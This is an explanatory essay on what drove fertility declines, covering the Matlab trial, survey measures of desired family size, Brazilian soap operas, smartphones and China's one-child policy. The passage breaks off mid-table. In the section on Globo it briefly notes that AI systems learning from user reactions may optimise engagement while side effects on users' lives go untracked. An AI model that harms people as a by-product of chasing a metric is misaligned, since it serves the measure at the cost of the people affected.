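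Saha and Bairagi (2007), in *Inconsistencies in the Relationship Between Contraceptive Use and Fertility in Bangladesh*, compared the treated and comparison areas from 1979 to 2000. In 1979, 30 percent of women in the treated area used contraception, against 16 percent in the comparison area, and the fertility rates were 4.8 and 6.3. But the number of children women said they wanted fell by much the same path in both areas, from about 4.0 in 1979 to about 2.5 in 2000. The program had apparently cut births by about 1.5 per woman by removing a constraint, without making women want fewer children than their untreated neighbors did. Saha and Bairagi had only three surveys of desired family size, from 1975, 1984 and 1999, and estimated the years in between, so they could have missed a brief difference between the areas.

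A shortage of supplies was not the only constraint. In 1975 an earlier Matlab project simply made pills and condoms available throughout its treatment area. Stinson, Phillips and colleagues, in *The demographic impact of the contraceptive distribution project*, found that use peaked at 18 percent in the first three months and then declined. Births were 10 percent lower in the first year of impact, but the difference faded.

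The later program did much more for women. *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* (Pritchett 1994) described it as making contraception "cheaper than free", because the visits also saved women travel and helped them deal with side effects and disapproving relatives. In 1984, 42 percent of women in the treated area thought that their husbands or others disapproved. Women there who felt such disapproval were 51 percentage points less likely to use contraception than those who did not, compared with a gap of 88 points in the comparison area. The visits may therefore have weakened a norm against contraception as well as removing a constraint on its use. Relative to national income, the program's core services cost about 35 times what Asian governments typically spent per woman, and each birth prevented cost more than Bangladesh's annual income per person.

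Births also fell in the comparison area, from 6.3 per woman in 1979 to 3.5 in 2000. The number of children women wanted fell by 1.5 over those years, so roughly half of the decline of 2.8 births can be attributed to a change in wants and the rest to a narrowing gap between wants and births. This split is only approximate because the two measures don't cover exactly the same women.

Bangladeshis had heard much official praise for small families by then, and some women may have named a low number to please the interviewer. But that would not explain why abortions in the comparison area rose from about 2 to 8.2 per 100 live births. In the treated area, where women had better contraception, the ratio fell slightly after 1979. Weaker taboos against abortion may explain some of the rise in the comparison area, but it is what we would expect if women had come to want fewer children and lacked a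 reliable way to prevent pregnancy.

A desired number can also leave out part of what a woman wants. A woman who says "two" may mean two living children, at least one of them a boy. In 2000 Bangladesh's national fertility rate was 3.3, but women wanted 2.5 children on average. Saha and Bairagi attributed about 0.2 of the gap to couples who kept trying for a son, and 0.3 to couples who had an extra child in case one died.

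### Why free contraception took years to spread

In the treated villages, contraceptive use rose from 40 percent of eligible women in 1983 to 63 percent in 1993. It is odd that use was still rising so long after free home delivery of contraceptives began. Munshi and Myaux (2006), in *Social norms and the fertility transition*, argued that women were waiting to find out what their neighbors would accept.

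Religious leaders and village elders had opposed the program, and some villagers called the health workers devils. One woman told an interviewer that God "has given the mouths and he will feed them." For her, family size was still outside what Coale called the calculus of conscious choice. Other women were open to contraception but had reason to fear ridicule or worse.

In Munshi and Myaux's model, each woman decides whether to use contraception and then meets another woman from her community at random. Contraception is worth *u* to her. If she uses it and meets a woman who does not, she suffers censure worth *l*. A woman who does not use it gains a little standing, *g*, when she meets and censures one who does. If a share *P* of women use contraception, a woman gains from joining them when

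*u* − (1 − *P*)*l* ≥ *Pg*,

which means that *P* must be at least (*l* − *u*)/(*l* − *g*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *l* is 6 and *g* is 2. Before the program, contraception is inconvenient and *u* is only 1. The threshold is then 5/4, which no share of women can reach, so nobody uses contraception. Free home delivery raises *u* to 4 and lowers the threshold to one half. A village where more than half of the women are open to contraception can now change, but the change may take years because each woman learns how open the others are only through occasional conversations. Where fewer than half are open to it, the old custom survives.

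Munshi and Myaux tested this idea using records of women in 70 villages from 1983 to 1993. About 18 percent of the villagers were Hindu and the rest Muslim. They spoke the same language, and one health worker served both groups. But custom kept young wives close to home, and they mostly visited relatives, so women rarely talked about such things with women of the other religion.

When contraceptive use among a village's Muslim women was ten percentage points higher, a Muslim woman's own chance of using it six months later was about 2.2 points higher, after adjusting for her age and her previous choice. The figure for Hindus was 1.6 points. Use among women of the other religion had no detectable effect on either group. When Munshi and Myaux grouped women within villages by age or literacy instead, each group responded to the other.

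Better supplies or a more persuasive health worker should have affected both religions, so neither explains this pattern well. Women with more schooling also responded more to their less educated neighbors than to one another, which is hard to explain if friends were passing on practical knowledge, such as news about side effects. Women who wanted medical information would probably have turned to educated women, whereas the choices of more conservative women were a better guide to how far opinion had moved.

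Munshi and Myaux's results are good evidence that a norm held back contraceptive use, but weaker evidence about what women privately wanted. They assumed that tastes stayed fixed, but acknowledged that a change in each group's preferences could also explain the results. They measured whether women used contraception, not how many children they hoped to have.

### What surveys from many countries can show

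Pritchett calculated a desired fertility rate for several dozen countries by recalculating each country's total fertility rate without the births that exceeded each mother's stated desired family size. Differences in this desired rate accounted for about 90 percent of the differences in actual fertility. Cameroon had an actual rate of 6.4 and a desired rate of 6.1 in 1978, while Sri Lanka's rates in 1987 were 2.6 and 2.2. Pritchett concluded that women in high-fertility countries had more children because they wanted more, and that family planning programs explained at most 5 percent of the differences between countries.

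To check whether mothers' habit of adjusting their ideals had skewed this result, Pritchett used a question about the future, which asked whether women with two, four or six children wanted another. The result barely changed. But the desired rate is the actual rate minus unwanted births, so the two will match closely wherever unwanted births are a small and fairly steady share of the total. Women's ideal family size, which they reported separately, accounted for only about 65 percent of the differences. Pritchett attributed the weaker match mainly to errors in measuring ideals.

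Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994), in *The Impact of Population Policies*, agreed with Pritchett that economic and social conditions were very important but rejected his conclusion that programs had only a small effect. Ibitoye, Casterline and Zhang (2022), in *Fertility Preferences and Contraceptive Change in Low‐ and Middle‐Income Countries*, argued the opposite of Pritchett. They used surveys from 59 countries between the 1970s and 2020 to examine why more married women were using modern contraception.

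Contraceptive use can rise because more women want to avoid pregnancy, or because women who already want to avoid it become more likely to use contraception. Between one survey and the next, modern contraceptive use rose by about 16 percentage points on average, while the share of women who wanted no more children rose by only 7. Ibitoye and colleagues separated the two effects and attributed less than 10 percent of the rise in use to changed preferences. India was a large exception, at more than 60 percent.

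### How a fall in desired family size can disappear

The low figure depends partly on the survey question. Interviewers asked women whether they wanted another child, and their answers can stay the same even when desired family size falls a lot.

Suppose every woman in a country wants four children, marries at 15, and gives birth at 18, 21, 24 and 27. A survey covers married women under 45, spread evenly by age. Each woman spends 30 years in that group and already has her four children for the last 18, so 60 percent of the women surveyed want no more.

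A generation later, every woman wants two children. She marries at 20 and gives birth at 24 and 30. She is in the surveyed group for 25 years, and for the last 15 she already has all the children she wants, so the survey again finds that 60 percent of women want no more.

| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Children each woman wants | 4 | 2 |
| Married years before 45 | 30 | 25 |
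| Years after her last wanted birth | 18 | 15 |
| Share who want no more children | 60% | 60% |
| Share of women with two children who want no more | 0% | 100% |

Now suppose that half of the women who want no more children use contraception in the first generation and all of them do in the second, leaving aside use between births. Use rises from 30 to 60 percent of married women. The basic method of Ibitoye and colleagues would attribute none of this rise to preferences, although desired family size has halved. An analyst who compared women with the same number of children would see the change in preferences.

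Something similar has happened in real surveys, though less neatly. Casterline, El-Zeini and Ibitoye (2024), in *Assessing Trends in the Desire to Avoid Pregnancy*, found that the share of women who wanted no more children rose by only 0.7 percentage points a decade across 51 countries. It would have risen by 2.7 points if women had still had as many children when interviewed as women in earlier surveys did. When Ibitoye and colleagues allowed for the number of children each woman had, they credited more of the rise in contraception to preferences, but still only about 15 percent.

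Bongaarts, in *Fertility transitions in the Global South*, gives a further reason to think the figure is too low. A woman who has the two children she wants by age 25 could have half a dozen more before menopause, so she has a strong reason to use contraception carefully. A woman who reaches her goal at 40 has a much weaker reason. A fall in desired family size may therefore make women who want no more children more likely to use contraception, yet the method counts this as better access or fewer obstacles. Ibitoye and colleagues also concede that their categories cannot show how strongly a woman wants to avoid pregnancy.

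Bongaarts's earlier work has the opposite fault of giving preferences too much credit. He and Dennis Hodgson attributed 31 to 39 percent of the rise in contraception, depending on the region, to preferences. They used a standard measure of "demand" that counts every woman who uses contraception as wanting to avoid pregnancy, even if she says she wants a baby soon. When more such women start using contraception, measured demand rises although nobody's wishes have changed. Casterline and colleagues found that preferences accounted for 28 percent of the change in a typical case under this measure, but only 3 percent under one based mainly on what women said they wanted in future.

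Bongaarts also faults Pritchett for inferring change over time from differences between countries. This is not quite fair, since Pritchett also compared two surveys from each of 17 countries and found that fertility had fallen by 1.08 births and desired fertility by 1.32. But later researchers had far more repeated surveys. Three studies that Bongaarts cites found that falling wanted fertility accounted for between 53 and 74 percent of the decline in births. One is John Casterline's 2009 lecture, *Demographic Transition and Unwanted Fertility*. Casterline could hold both views because explaining a rise in contraceptive use is different from explaining a fall in births.

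| Work | What it explains | Share credited to wants |
|---|---|---|
| Pritchett | Differences in births between countries | About 90% |
| Three studies cited by Bongaarts | Fall in births over time | 53–74% |
| Ibitoye and colleagues | Rise in modern contraception | Under 10%, or about 15% after allowing for number of children |
| Casterline and colleagues | Rise in contraception | 3% or 28%, depending on the measure |

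The best available estimate is that changes in wants account for 53 to 74 percent of the fall in births, though this is probably a little high. Bongaarts points out that the three studies count all of women's extra effort to avoid unwanted births as a change in wants. Mothers' reluctance to call a birth unwanted probably raises the estimate too.

Even if wants account for more than half of the fall, values need not have changed that much. In the earlier example, changed constraints alone took the couple from six births to two. If constraints explained the whole fall, births should have fallen most in the countries where income, schooling and survival improved most. But Gobbi, Hannusch and Rossi (2025), in *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition*, found that changes in these conditions explained at most 7 percent of the differences in how far countries' fertility fell between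 1960 and 2010. The comparison cannot rule out a large effect that all countries shared, and errors in the older data would make any pattern look weaker. Still, it suggests that these conditions alone did not determine how far fertility fell in each country.

### Large families in sub-Saharan Africa

Better access to contraception would reduce births less in sub-Saharan Africa than it did in Matlab, because women in the region want more children. In *Traditional supports and contemporary disruptors of high fertility desires in sub-Saharan Africa*, Church, Chettri and colleagues put the region's average desired family size at 5.0, compared with 2.9 in other low- and middle-income countries. They also report that women there have few unwanted births.

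Wants are changing in Africa, though slowly in most countries. Casterline and colleagues found that among women there with the same number of children, the share who wanted to stop rose by 2.7 percentage points a decade, almost exactly the same rate as elsewhere. Kenya changed much faster between 1978 and 1989, when the share of married women who wanted no more children rose by about three percentage points a year, according to Ibitoye and colleagues. The pace then slowed.

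It is less clear how much these changes contributed to contraceptive use. Feyisetan and Casterline (1999), in *Fertility preferences and contraceptive change in developing countries*, concluded that preferences mattered more in sub-Saharan Africa than elsewhere. With two more decades of surveys, Ibitoye and colleagues found that preferences mattered less there than in Asia. Much of the rise in contraceptive use in Africa came from women who wanted to delay their next child, and a woman can use contraception this way for years and still want five children.

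Some of the wish for large families reflects constraints. Where the state pays no pension, parents rely on their children in old age, and Gobbi and colleagues report that expanding pensions in Namibia and Brazil lowered fertility by about 1 to 1.3 children. But they find that births in most of sub-Saharan Africa have fallen less than expected given the region's economic and health progress. They attribute part of this shortfall to marriage and inheritance customs, including polygamy.

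Nearly all of this evidence depends on the Demographic and Health Surveys, a series of national surveys that the United States largely paid for. In early 2025 the US government cut off the funding, which disrupted surveys under way. The loss matters most in Africa, where desired family size still has the furthest to fall and few countries have a good substitute. Researchers can recover past births fairly well in later surveys by asking mothers for dates, but they can't reliably recover how many children those mothers wanted at the time.

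### Campaigns for small families

In Matlab, desired family size fell by about as much in the untreated villages as in the treated ones, so something other than the trial must have lowered it. Possible causes include child survival, schooling, and the national campaign for small families, which reached people in both halves of the district. If the campaign changed how many children people wanted equally in both halves, a comparison between them could not detect its effect.

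Bangladesh was one of many countries with such a campaign. De Silva and Tenreyro's *Population-Control Policies and Fertility Convergence* traces how fear of rapid population growth led foundations, foreign donors and governments to promote birth control from the 1950s onward. By 1976, 40 countries with 58 percent of the world's people had policies to lower fertility. Many early programs only supplied contraceptives and had little success in more traditional societies, so governments began trying to change how many children people wanted. Bangladesh told its citizens that "one child is ideal, two children are enough". India put its slogan on billboards and buildings, and Singapore gave away key chains and coasters.

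Governments also used money and force, from payments for sterilization in India to China's one-child policy. These measures changed the constraints on couples, whereas the slogans were meant to change the norm for family size.

De Silva and Tenreyro found that fertility fell further between 1960 and 2013 in countries with better-funded or stronger family planning programs, after allowing for changes in income, schooling, urbanization and infant deaths. They also looked at the share of women who had heard or seen family planning messages in the media. Where that share was ten percentage points higher, fertility fell by about half a child more. This result comes from only 30 countries, half of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

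De Silva and Tenreyro present these results as associations, not proof of cause. A government may campaign harder where people are already receptive, and countries with policies to lower births started with the highest fertility, so they had further to fall. But by 2013 their average fertility was lower than that of countries whose governments had not intervened.

Only a few studies have tested whether such messages change wants. De Silva and Tenreyro cite an experiment in Uganda in which Oriana Bandiera and colleagues found that adolescent girls who received information about sex, reproduction and marriage wanted fewer children. The program also offered vocational training, so some of the girls may have wanted fewer children because they expected to earn more.

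If the campaigns did reduce the number of children people wanted, earlier values helped produce the change, but often not those of the parents and grandparents whose large families the slogans criticized. John D. Rockefeller III, who founded the Population Council in 1952, worried about resources and political instability in poor countries. Some governments tried to show that small families were compatible with what people already believed. Indonesia published a pamphlet reporting that four of its five official religions generally accepted family planning. A devout couple who read it could decide to stop at two children without giving up any religious beliefs.

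## Brazil's soap operas: media that changed family size without aiming to

Brazil had no national campaign for small families. The military government that took power in 1964 cared more about settling remote borderlands than about slowing population growth, and for a time advertising contraceptives was illegal. Yet the total fertility rate fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 2.9 in 1991. Part of the reason seems to be the evening soap operas, or *novelas*, of Rede Globo, a commercial television network.

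### Small families on the screen

Globo began broadcasting in 1965. Brazil's military rulers saw television as a way to unite the country, so they subsidized loans for television sets and favored Globo over other networks. Eight percent of households had a set in 1970 and 81 percent in 1991. A typical novela drew 60 to 80 million viewers, many of whom read little.

La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, examined the effect of these programs on births. For the 2008 draft, they went through the plots of 115 novelas that Globo showed in its two most popular time slots between 1965 and 1999. Of the heroines younger than 50, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had one. By comparison, Brazilian women in their early forties in 1970 had borne 6.4 children on average.

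The novelas did not openly discuss family planning, and their families were small for other reasons. A plot usually followed four or five households, and giving each one six children would have made the cast unmanageable. Several writers opposed the regime and had turned to television because of censorship, and they wrote about women with careers, love affairs and little respect for tradition. In a 1994 focus group, women used photographs and drawings to portray television families as small, rich and happy, and ordinary families as poor and unhappy, with more children.

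### What happened when the signal arrived

Globo's signal reached 4 of Brazil's 3,659 local areas in 1970, about 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. La Ferrara and colleagues could therefore compare the change in births in areas where the signal had just arrived with the change over the same years in areas still without it. They used three censuses, and used the ages of the children living with each woman to work out when she had given birth between 1979 and 1991.

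In the draft, Globo's arrival lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.55 percentage points, or about 6 percent. The published estimate equals the effect of 1.6 more years of schooling.

| Age | Average chance of a birth in a year | Drop with Globo, in percentage points | Drop as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | 9.9% | 0.24 (not statistically significant) | 2% |
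| 25–34 | 13.5% | 0.93 | 7% |
| 35–44 | 5.7% | 0.73 | 13% |
| All, 15–49 | 9.4% | 0.55 | 6% |

Women stopped having children earlier rather than starting later. This matches the national pattern, in which the average woman had one child by the age of 24 in both 1970 and 1991. Women with little education responded most. The estimates imply a drop of about 1.4 points for a woman with no schooling and none for a woman with seven or eight years of it.

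Globo reached richer areas first, where births might have been falling faster anyway. But governments gave out broadcasting licenses largely as political favors, and La Ferrara and colleagues found no decline in births in the ten years before the signal came. Births dropped as soon as it arrived and stayed lower for the next ten years. Areas that would get Globo only by the next census showed no early effect, and neither did areas whose neighbors already had it. Something else could have caused the drop, but it would have had to arrive with the signal in many places and in different years.

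The soap operas' effect is modest compared with the halving of Brazil's fertility rate between 1970 and 1991, so most of that decline must have had other causes.

### Whether the stories mattered

Births might have fallen whatever Globo showed, because couples who spend the evening watching television have less time for each other. La Ferrara and colleagues therefore looked for signs that viewers responded to the stories. Using school records from 366 areas, they checked whether the twenty most common names among children born in 1994 included the name of a main character from that year's novelas. They found a match in 33 percent of the areas with Globo and 8.5 percent of the areas without it. Choosing a baby's name is a much smaller decision than choosing whether to have a child, but the result does show that some parents drew on the novelas in their family lives.

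Births also fell more in the years after a soap opera showed a heroine rising in society, and more among women within four years of a heroine's age. Couples spending less time together would not easily explain either result.

The comparison with SBT, Brazil's second network, is less convincing. SBT relied on imported shows, including Mexican and American soap operas, and its arrival had no statistically significant effect on births. But in areas without Globo, the estimated drop was 0.40 percentage points with a standard error of 0.37, so SBT's true effect could easily have been as large as Globo's.

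### New wants or new possibilities

The census did not ask Brazilians how many children they wanted. In *Mass Media and Social Change* (2015), a later survey of the field, La Ferrara distinguishes three ways media can change behavior: by giving people information, changing their preferences and taking up their time. She says that researchers can rarely separate the effects of information from those of changed preferences.

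A viewer could have learned from the novelas, which gave no lessons in contraception, that a woman with one child might be prosperous and loved. The programs could have led her to have fewer children in three ways that birth records would not distinguish. If she had always wanted prosperity and now thought a small family would help, her beliefs changed but her tastes did not. If she came to want the heroine's life for its own sake, her tastes changed. She may also have expected less gossip if she stopped at two, because she knew her neighbors watched the same program, and that would be a change in the norm.

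Women over 30 had fewer births as soon as the Globo signal arrived, though almost none of them had watched Globo as teenagers. The speed of this response makes a new belief or a weaker norm seem more likely than a new taste for smaller families, as with the British couples who read about the 1877 trial in their newspapers. Many of these women already had several children and may have needed only a little encouragement to stop.

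Some direct evidence about women's desire for children comes from Nigeria, where La Ferrara used distance and terrain to predict how well each district received the main television network. Where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, the share of women who wanted another child was about 2 percentage points lower, but the number of births was not clearly lower. Across a larger group of African countries, however, women in homes with a television were about as likely to want another child as similar women in homes without one.

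### Cable television in Indian villages

*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2007) drew on interviews about attitudes before and after cable television arrived, which the Brazilian study lacked. Interviewers visited households in 180 Indian villages each year from 2001 to 2003, and 21 of the villages got cable in that period. Afterward, women there found wife-beating less acceptable, reported more say over their own lives and were less likely to want their next child to be a boy. They also had fewer births, mainly because they waited longer between them.

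No campaign had asked for these changes. According to the NBER's *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India*, Jensen and Oster suggested that people copy what looks desirable even when nobody urges them to. The preference for sons fell within a year or two, which is a change in what people said they wanted. But it concerns the sex of the next child, not the number of children, and women who wait longer between births may still have as many.

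In *All You Need is Cable TV?*, Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018) reran Jensen and Oster's analysis and reproduced most of it, but found that one of the six questions about wife-beating had been misdescribed. Jensen and Oster described it as asking about a wife whose family had not provided expected gifts, but interviewers had asked about a wife who misused household money. Without that question, the effect on attitudes to beating was smaller and only marginally significant. A post on the World Bank's development blog defended the original index and accused the replicators of "running fast and loose" with it.

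That dispute does not affect the result on sons. Two other findings by Iversen and Palmer-Jones matter more here. The sample may be too small to detect effects of this size reliably, which raises the risk that some positive results are flukes. Cable also had no effect on the status of women with no schooling, who made up more than half of the sample. In Brazil, the least educated women had responded most.

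### The dispute over *16 and Pregnant*

The MTV reality show *16 and Pregnant* followed American teenagers through pregnancy and birth, including the pain, the lost sleep and the trouble with boyfriends. In *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, Kearney and Levine estimated that the show reduced teen births by 4.3 percent and found that it led to more Google searches and tweets about contraception.

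MTV showed the program everywhere at once, so Kearney and Levine could not compare places that had it with places that did not yet. Instead, they used MTV's earlier ratings to predict where more people would watch, then compared changes in teen births. This method works only if teen births would have changed at the same rate in areas with many and few MTV viewers without the show. Suppose teen births had already been falling one percentage point a year faster where MTV was popular, for some unrelated reason. After three years, the show would seem to have cut births by 3 percent even if it had no effect.

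Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2018), in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, extended the data further back and found an "effect" of the show long before it first aired. Kearney and Levine had answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?* (2016), pointing out that their critics could reproduce their results. But the main disagreement is about whether the comparison was fair, and the earlier "effect" is a strong sign that it was not. The 4.3 percent figure is therefore poor evidence. The Brazilian study passed the same kind of test, which was possible because Globo spread over decades.

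### Smartphones and falling births since 2007

American births began a long decline in 2007, the year Apple released the iPhone. Economists first blamed the financial crisis, but births did not recover when the economy did, as Axios' *The iPhone lowered the birth rate, new paper finds* (2026) notes.

The best study so far relies on AT&T's exclusive deal to carry the iPhone in the United States, which lasted until February 2011. In *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, Myers and Hooper (2026) compared births across places with different AT&T coverage. They found that access to the iPhone lowered births by 4.5 to 8.0 percent among women aged 15 to 19 and by 3.2 to 6.6 percent among those aged 20 to 24, with smaller drops at older ages. When they repeated the analysis with the coverage of Verizon and Sprint, which didn't sell the iPhone before 2011, they found no effect on births.

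Critics quoted in the National Catholic Register's *Smartphones and Fertility* object that the recession also began in 2007 and that contraception and the abortion pill were becoming easier to get. The test with the other networks is a fairly good answer, because a general trend in well-connected places should have shown up with those networks too, but it would not detect a trend limited to AT&T's territory.

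American births per woman of childbearing age have fallen 22 percent since 2007, and Myers and Hooper also calculate that the iPhone's spread explains 33 to 52 percent of that fall. This estimate is less certain than the local comparison because it extrapolates from differences between places to the whole country.

Another 2026 study, by Nathan Hudson and Hernan Moscoso Boedo, covers more of the world. According to The Free Press Journal's *Smartphones, social media emerge as primary drivers of global birth rate collapse*, they found that births fell earliest and furthest in countries that got fast mobile internet first. The study's design is weaker, though, because those countries differ from the rest in many other ways.

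None of these results shows that phones made people want fewer children. Myers and Hooper found survey evidence that people spend less time together in person, use more pornography and have less sex. One of them argues in ProMarket's *America's most effective birth control wasn't a policy. It was a phone* (2026) that phones compete for the attention people would otherwise give each other. On this theory, a woman could want two children all along and not meet anyone to have them with. Euronews (2026) reports that the gap between wanted and actual family size in Germany recently doubled to 0.41 children, and a German government researcher attributes the fall in births to people postponing having children.

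The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde thinks wants and norms have changed as well. Interviewed by Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, he ranks a worldwide change in social norms first among the causes of low fertility and links it to phones and social media. He argues that young women in countries where wives do most of the housework can now see how women live elsewhere, and refuse that arrangement. This would be the Globo effect on a far larger scale, but it is still a conjecture. He also lists service jobs for women, longer education and expensive housing as causes, and nobody has yet measured how much each contributed.

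### A side effect that no one was tracking

Globo wanted viewers, and La Ferrara describes its influence on family life as mostly a by-product of commercial success. Some of its writers hoped to change how Brazilians thought about authority and women, but there is no sign that anyone at the network set out to lower births. The generals who helped Globo grow wanted people to settle the borderlands, but the network they promoted led Brazilians to have fewer children. Sociologists suspected a link between Globo and lower birth rates by the 1980s, but the first estimate for the whole country came more than forty years after the network went on the air.

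A simple equation from La Ferrara's survey helps to explain how this can happen. A person has *T* hours and spends *h* of them watching television. Some outcome *Y*, which for La Ferrara might be a health choice, is

*Y* = *mh* + (*T* − *h*) = *T* + (*m* − 1)*h*,

where *m* is the effect of an hour of viewing compared with an hour of anything else. La Ferrara uses the equation to ask how much educational content a government should put in a program. It applies equally well to a network that cares only about *h*. Such a network picks whatever content draws viewers, and *m* comes with it. Unless *m* happens to be exactly 1, the side effect grows as the network becomes more successful.

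Suppose *Y* is a woman's inclination to have another child, *T* is 5 and *m* is 0.5. Two hours of television lower *Y* from 5 to 4. A hit novela that keeps her watching for a third hour lowers it to 3.5. Ratings measure the extra hour but not the lost half point, so the network has no reason to correct the drop or even to find out about it.

Globo also had no obvious reason to want viewers to have small families. If women with fewer children had watched more television, the network could have raised its ratings over time by repeating whatever made families smaller, even if its managers never understood why it worked. AI systems that learn from users' reactions can face a similar incentive.

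In Brazil, the soap operas' unintended effect on family size seems to have come largely from their stories, and the writers could probably have given their heroines a few more children without losing much of the audience. If the theory about phones is right, changing what people see on them would help less, because phones take up time that people would otherwise spend together.

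## China's one-child policy: a hundred-year plan that changed what the next generation wanted

China's government set out to make families smaller, whereas Globo had done so in Brazil without meaning to. The government penalized couples who had more children than allowed, and its population projections ran a century ahead. From 1980 to 2015 it limited most urban couples to one child. Births have kept falling since the limit ended, and city dwellers who grew up as only children because of it seem to want fewer children than they would have wanted otherwise. China is therefore a rare chance to test whether a change imposed on parents can alter what their children want.

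### Song Jian's projections

Song Jian was a leading missile scientist and an expert in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system such as a rocket toward a target. While traveling abroad in the 1970s, he learned of *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome that warned of disaster if population and industry kept growing. According to Susan Greenhalgh's *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), Song "boldly and arbitrarily" modified the Club of Rome's work, applied it to China and persuaded its leaders that one child per couple was the only solution.

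In 1979, Song and a colleague, Li Guangyuan, presented computer projections of six possible futures at a symposium in Chengdu (Guo, Yi and Zhang 2026, *From Birth Control to Pronatalism*). They calculated that China would have more than 3 billion people by 2050 if women went on having three children each. Song thought the best population for 2080 was under 700 million, but China already had about a billion people. To get below 700 million, couples would have to stop at close to one child each. Salvo's *China Bound* quotes a Chinese radio report from early 1980 that called the data for the next hundred years "dazzling" and expressed support for getting every couple to have just one child by 1985.

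The usual equation for births in such a projection is

*B* = *b* × (*h*₁*W*₁ + *h*₂*W*₂ + …),

where *W*₁, *W*₂ and so on are the numbers of women at each age, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the shares of childbearing that happen at those ages, and *b* is the total fertility rate. An analyst can enter any value of *b* for any year and calculate the population decades later. A control theorist works backward, from a target such as 700 million people in 2080 to the values of *b* that would lead there.

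Guo, Yi and Zhang think the more cautious arguments of social scientists lost out to these figures partly because defense scientists had enormous prestige. But the move to one child was already under way, and Song's numbers probably hardened it. Liang Zhongtang, who argued for a two-child limit instead, recounts in *「一胎化」政策形成的時代背景*, an article on the policy's origins, that family planning officials were telling couples in mid-1978 that one child was best and two the most they should have. A few months later the officials allowed only one. China's leaders were worried that the huge generation born in the 1960s was about to start having children.

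### What the plan needed people to want

On September 25, 1980, the Communist Party published an open letter that asked its members to have only one child. Dialogue Earth's *Time to drop the one-child policy* reports that the letter set a goal of keeping the population under 1.2 billion until the end of the century. The party warned that at 2.2 children per couple, China would have 1.3 billion people in 20 years and 1.5 billion in 40. The letter also suggested that the policy could change after 30 years. A demographer who drafted a report for the party's leaders that year also intended the limit to last one generation, 25 years or at most 30.

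A thousand women who have one child each will have fewer than 500 daughters, and if those daughters also have one child each, they will have fewer than 250. For the population to hold steady at 700 million, or at any other size, the fertility rate must eventually return to about 2.1 children per woman. The government could punish couples for having a second child, but after it lifted the limit, it could only hope that they wanted two.

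The projection equation does not connect *b* in 2015 with *b* in 1985. A planner who relies on it would assume that births can be lowered for thirty years and then raised again, as if the people deciding whether to have children in the later period had not grown up with the results of the earlier reduction. The plan's optimization horizon, meaning how far ahead its makers counted the results of their actions, was a hundred years. Almost everyone whose childbearing they hoped to influence over that time had not yet been born in 1980.

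Song and the officials who adopted his ideas were also trying to reach a certain population size, not to give people the families they wanted. Couples' wishes mattered mainly when couples resisted. Officials fined parents for extra births and punished some of them at work. After strong opposition in the countryside, the government let many rural couples have a second child from 1984, especially if the first was a girl, and it generally allowed ethnic minorities more than one. It tightened enforcement again in 1991, when it made local officials' careers depend on meeting population targets. The rule stayed strictest for urban members of the Han majority, so most studies of its long-term effects focus on them.

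### The fall before 1980

Most of China's fertility decline came before the one-child policy. The total fertility rate was about six in 1970 and below three by 1978, and annual births fell from more than 27 million to about 17 million. Many Westerners credit the policy with this decline, a belief that the sociologist Martin Whyte and his colleagues Wang Feng and Cai Yong have tried to correct.

The government had already begun a campaign in the early 1970s under the slogan "Later, Longer, Fewer". It told people to marry in their mid-twenties, wait at least three years between births and have no more than two children. The campaign was officially voluntary, but Guo, Yi and Zhang cite evidence from Whyte and his colleagues that birth planning workers in villages and workplaces put people under severe pressure.

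Researchers disagree about how much the campaign mattered. Guo, Yi and Zhang report that Yi Chen and Yingfei Huang credited it with about half of the decline in the 1970s, while Kimberly Babiarz and colleagues put its share at about 30 percent, or 0.95 births per woman. Even the higher estimate leaves about half of the decline to other causes, which may include better child survival. Deaths before the age of five had dropped from 206 to 111 per 1,000 births between 1950 and 1970, largely because of vaccination, hygiene and the basic rural health workers known as barefoot doctors.

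Fertility rose at first under the stricter policy that followed, from about 2.3 births per woman in 1980 to almost 2.9 in 1982, partly because women hurried to have children they would otherwise have had a few years later. Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China*, estimated what would have happened without the birth limits by combining data from other countries into a "synthetic China". They found that the campaign of the 1970s was critical in lowering fertility and that the one-child policy added much less. They concluded that births would have followed a very similar path if the government had kept the milder policy and the economy had developed normally.

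*Formal comment on "Assessing the impact of the 'one-child policy' in China"* (Goodkind, 2019) objected that Gietel-Basten and colleagues chose subjectively which features of other countries to match, and therefore underestimated the effect of birth limits. China is so unusual that good comparisons are hard to find, so neither side can settle how much the limits affected the national total. But even if they had little effect on that total, they could still have greatly affected the urban families on whom the government enforced them most strictly.

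### A model of daughters who follow their mothers

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Intergenerational Impact of Birth-Control Policies on Fertility*, built a model that includes the link missing from the projection equation. In it, a woman has an income *y* and each child costs *p*. She chooses her consumption *c* and her number of children *n*, so *c* + *pn* = *y*. Her satisfaction is

ln *c* + *g* ln *n* − *s*|ln *n* − ln *m*|,

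where *m* is the number of children her mother had. The number *g* measures how much she values children, and *s* measures how much it bothers her to depart from her mother's example.

If *s* were zero, she would have *g*/(1 + *g*) × *y*/*p* children. When *s* is positive, her decision depends on which side of her mother's number she is on. If she already has as many children as her mother did, another one takes her further from the example, so she behaves like a woman who values children at only *g* − *s*. If she has fewer, another child brings her closer, and she behaves as if she valued children at *g* + *s*. There is therefore a range of family sizes, from

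(*g* − *s*)/(1 + *g* − *s*) × *y*/*p* to (*g* + *s*)/(1 + *g* + *s*) × *y*/*p*,

within which she simply copies her mother. If her mother's number lies outside the range, she goes to the nearer end of it.

Suppose that *g* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.2, and that children become more expensive relative to income in each generation. The last column shows what happens if the government holds the mothers to one child each and then lifts the limit permanently.

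| Generation | Income divided by cost of a child | Range in which a woman copies her mother | Children without a policy | Children if only the mothers face a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmothers | 15 | 3.5–6.2 | 6 | 6 |
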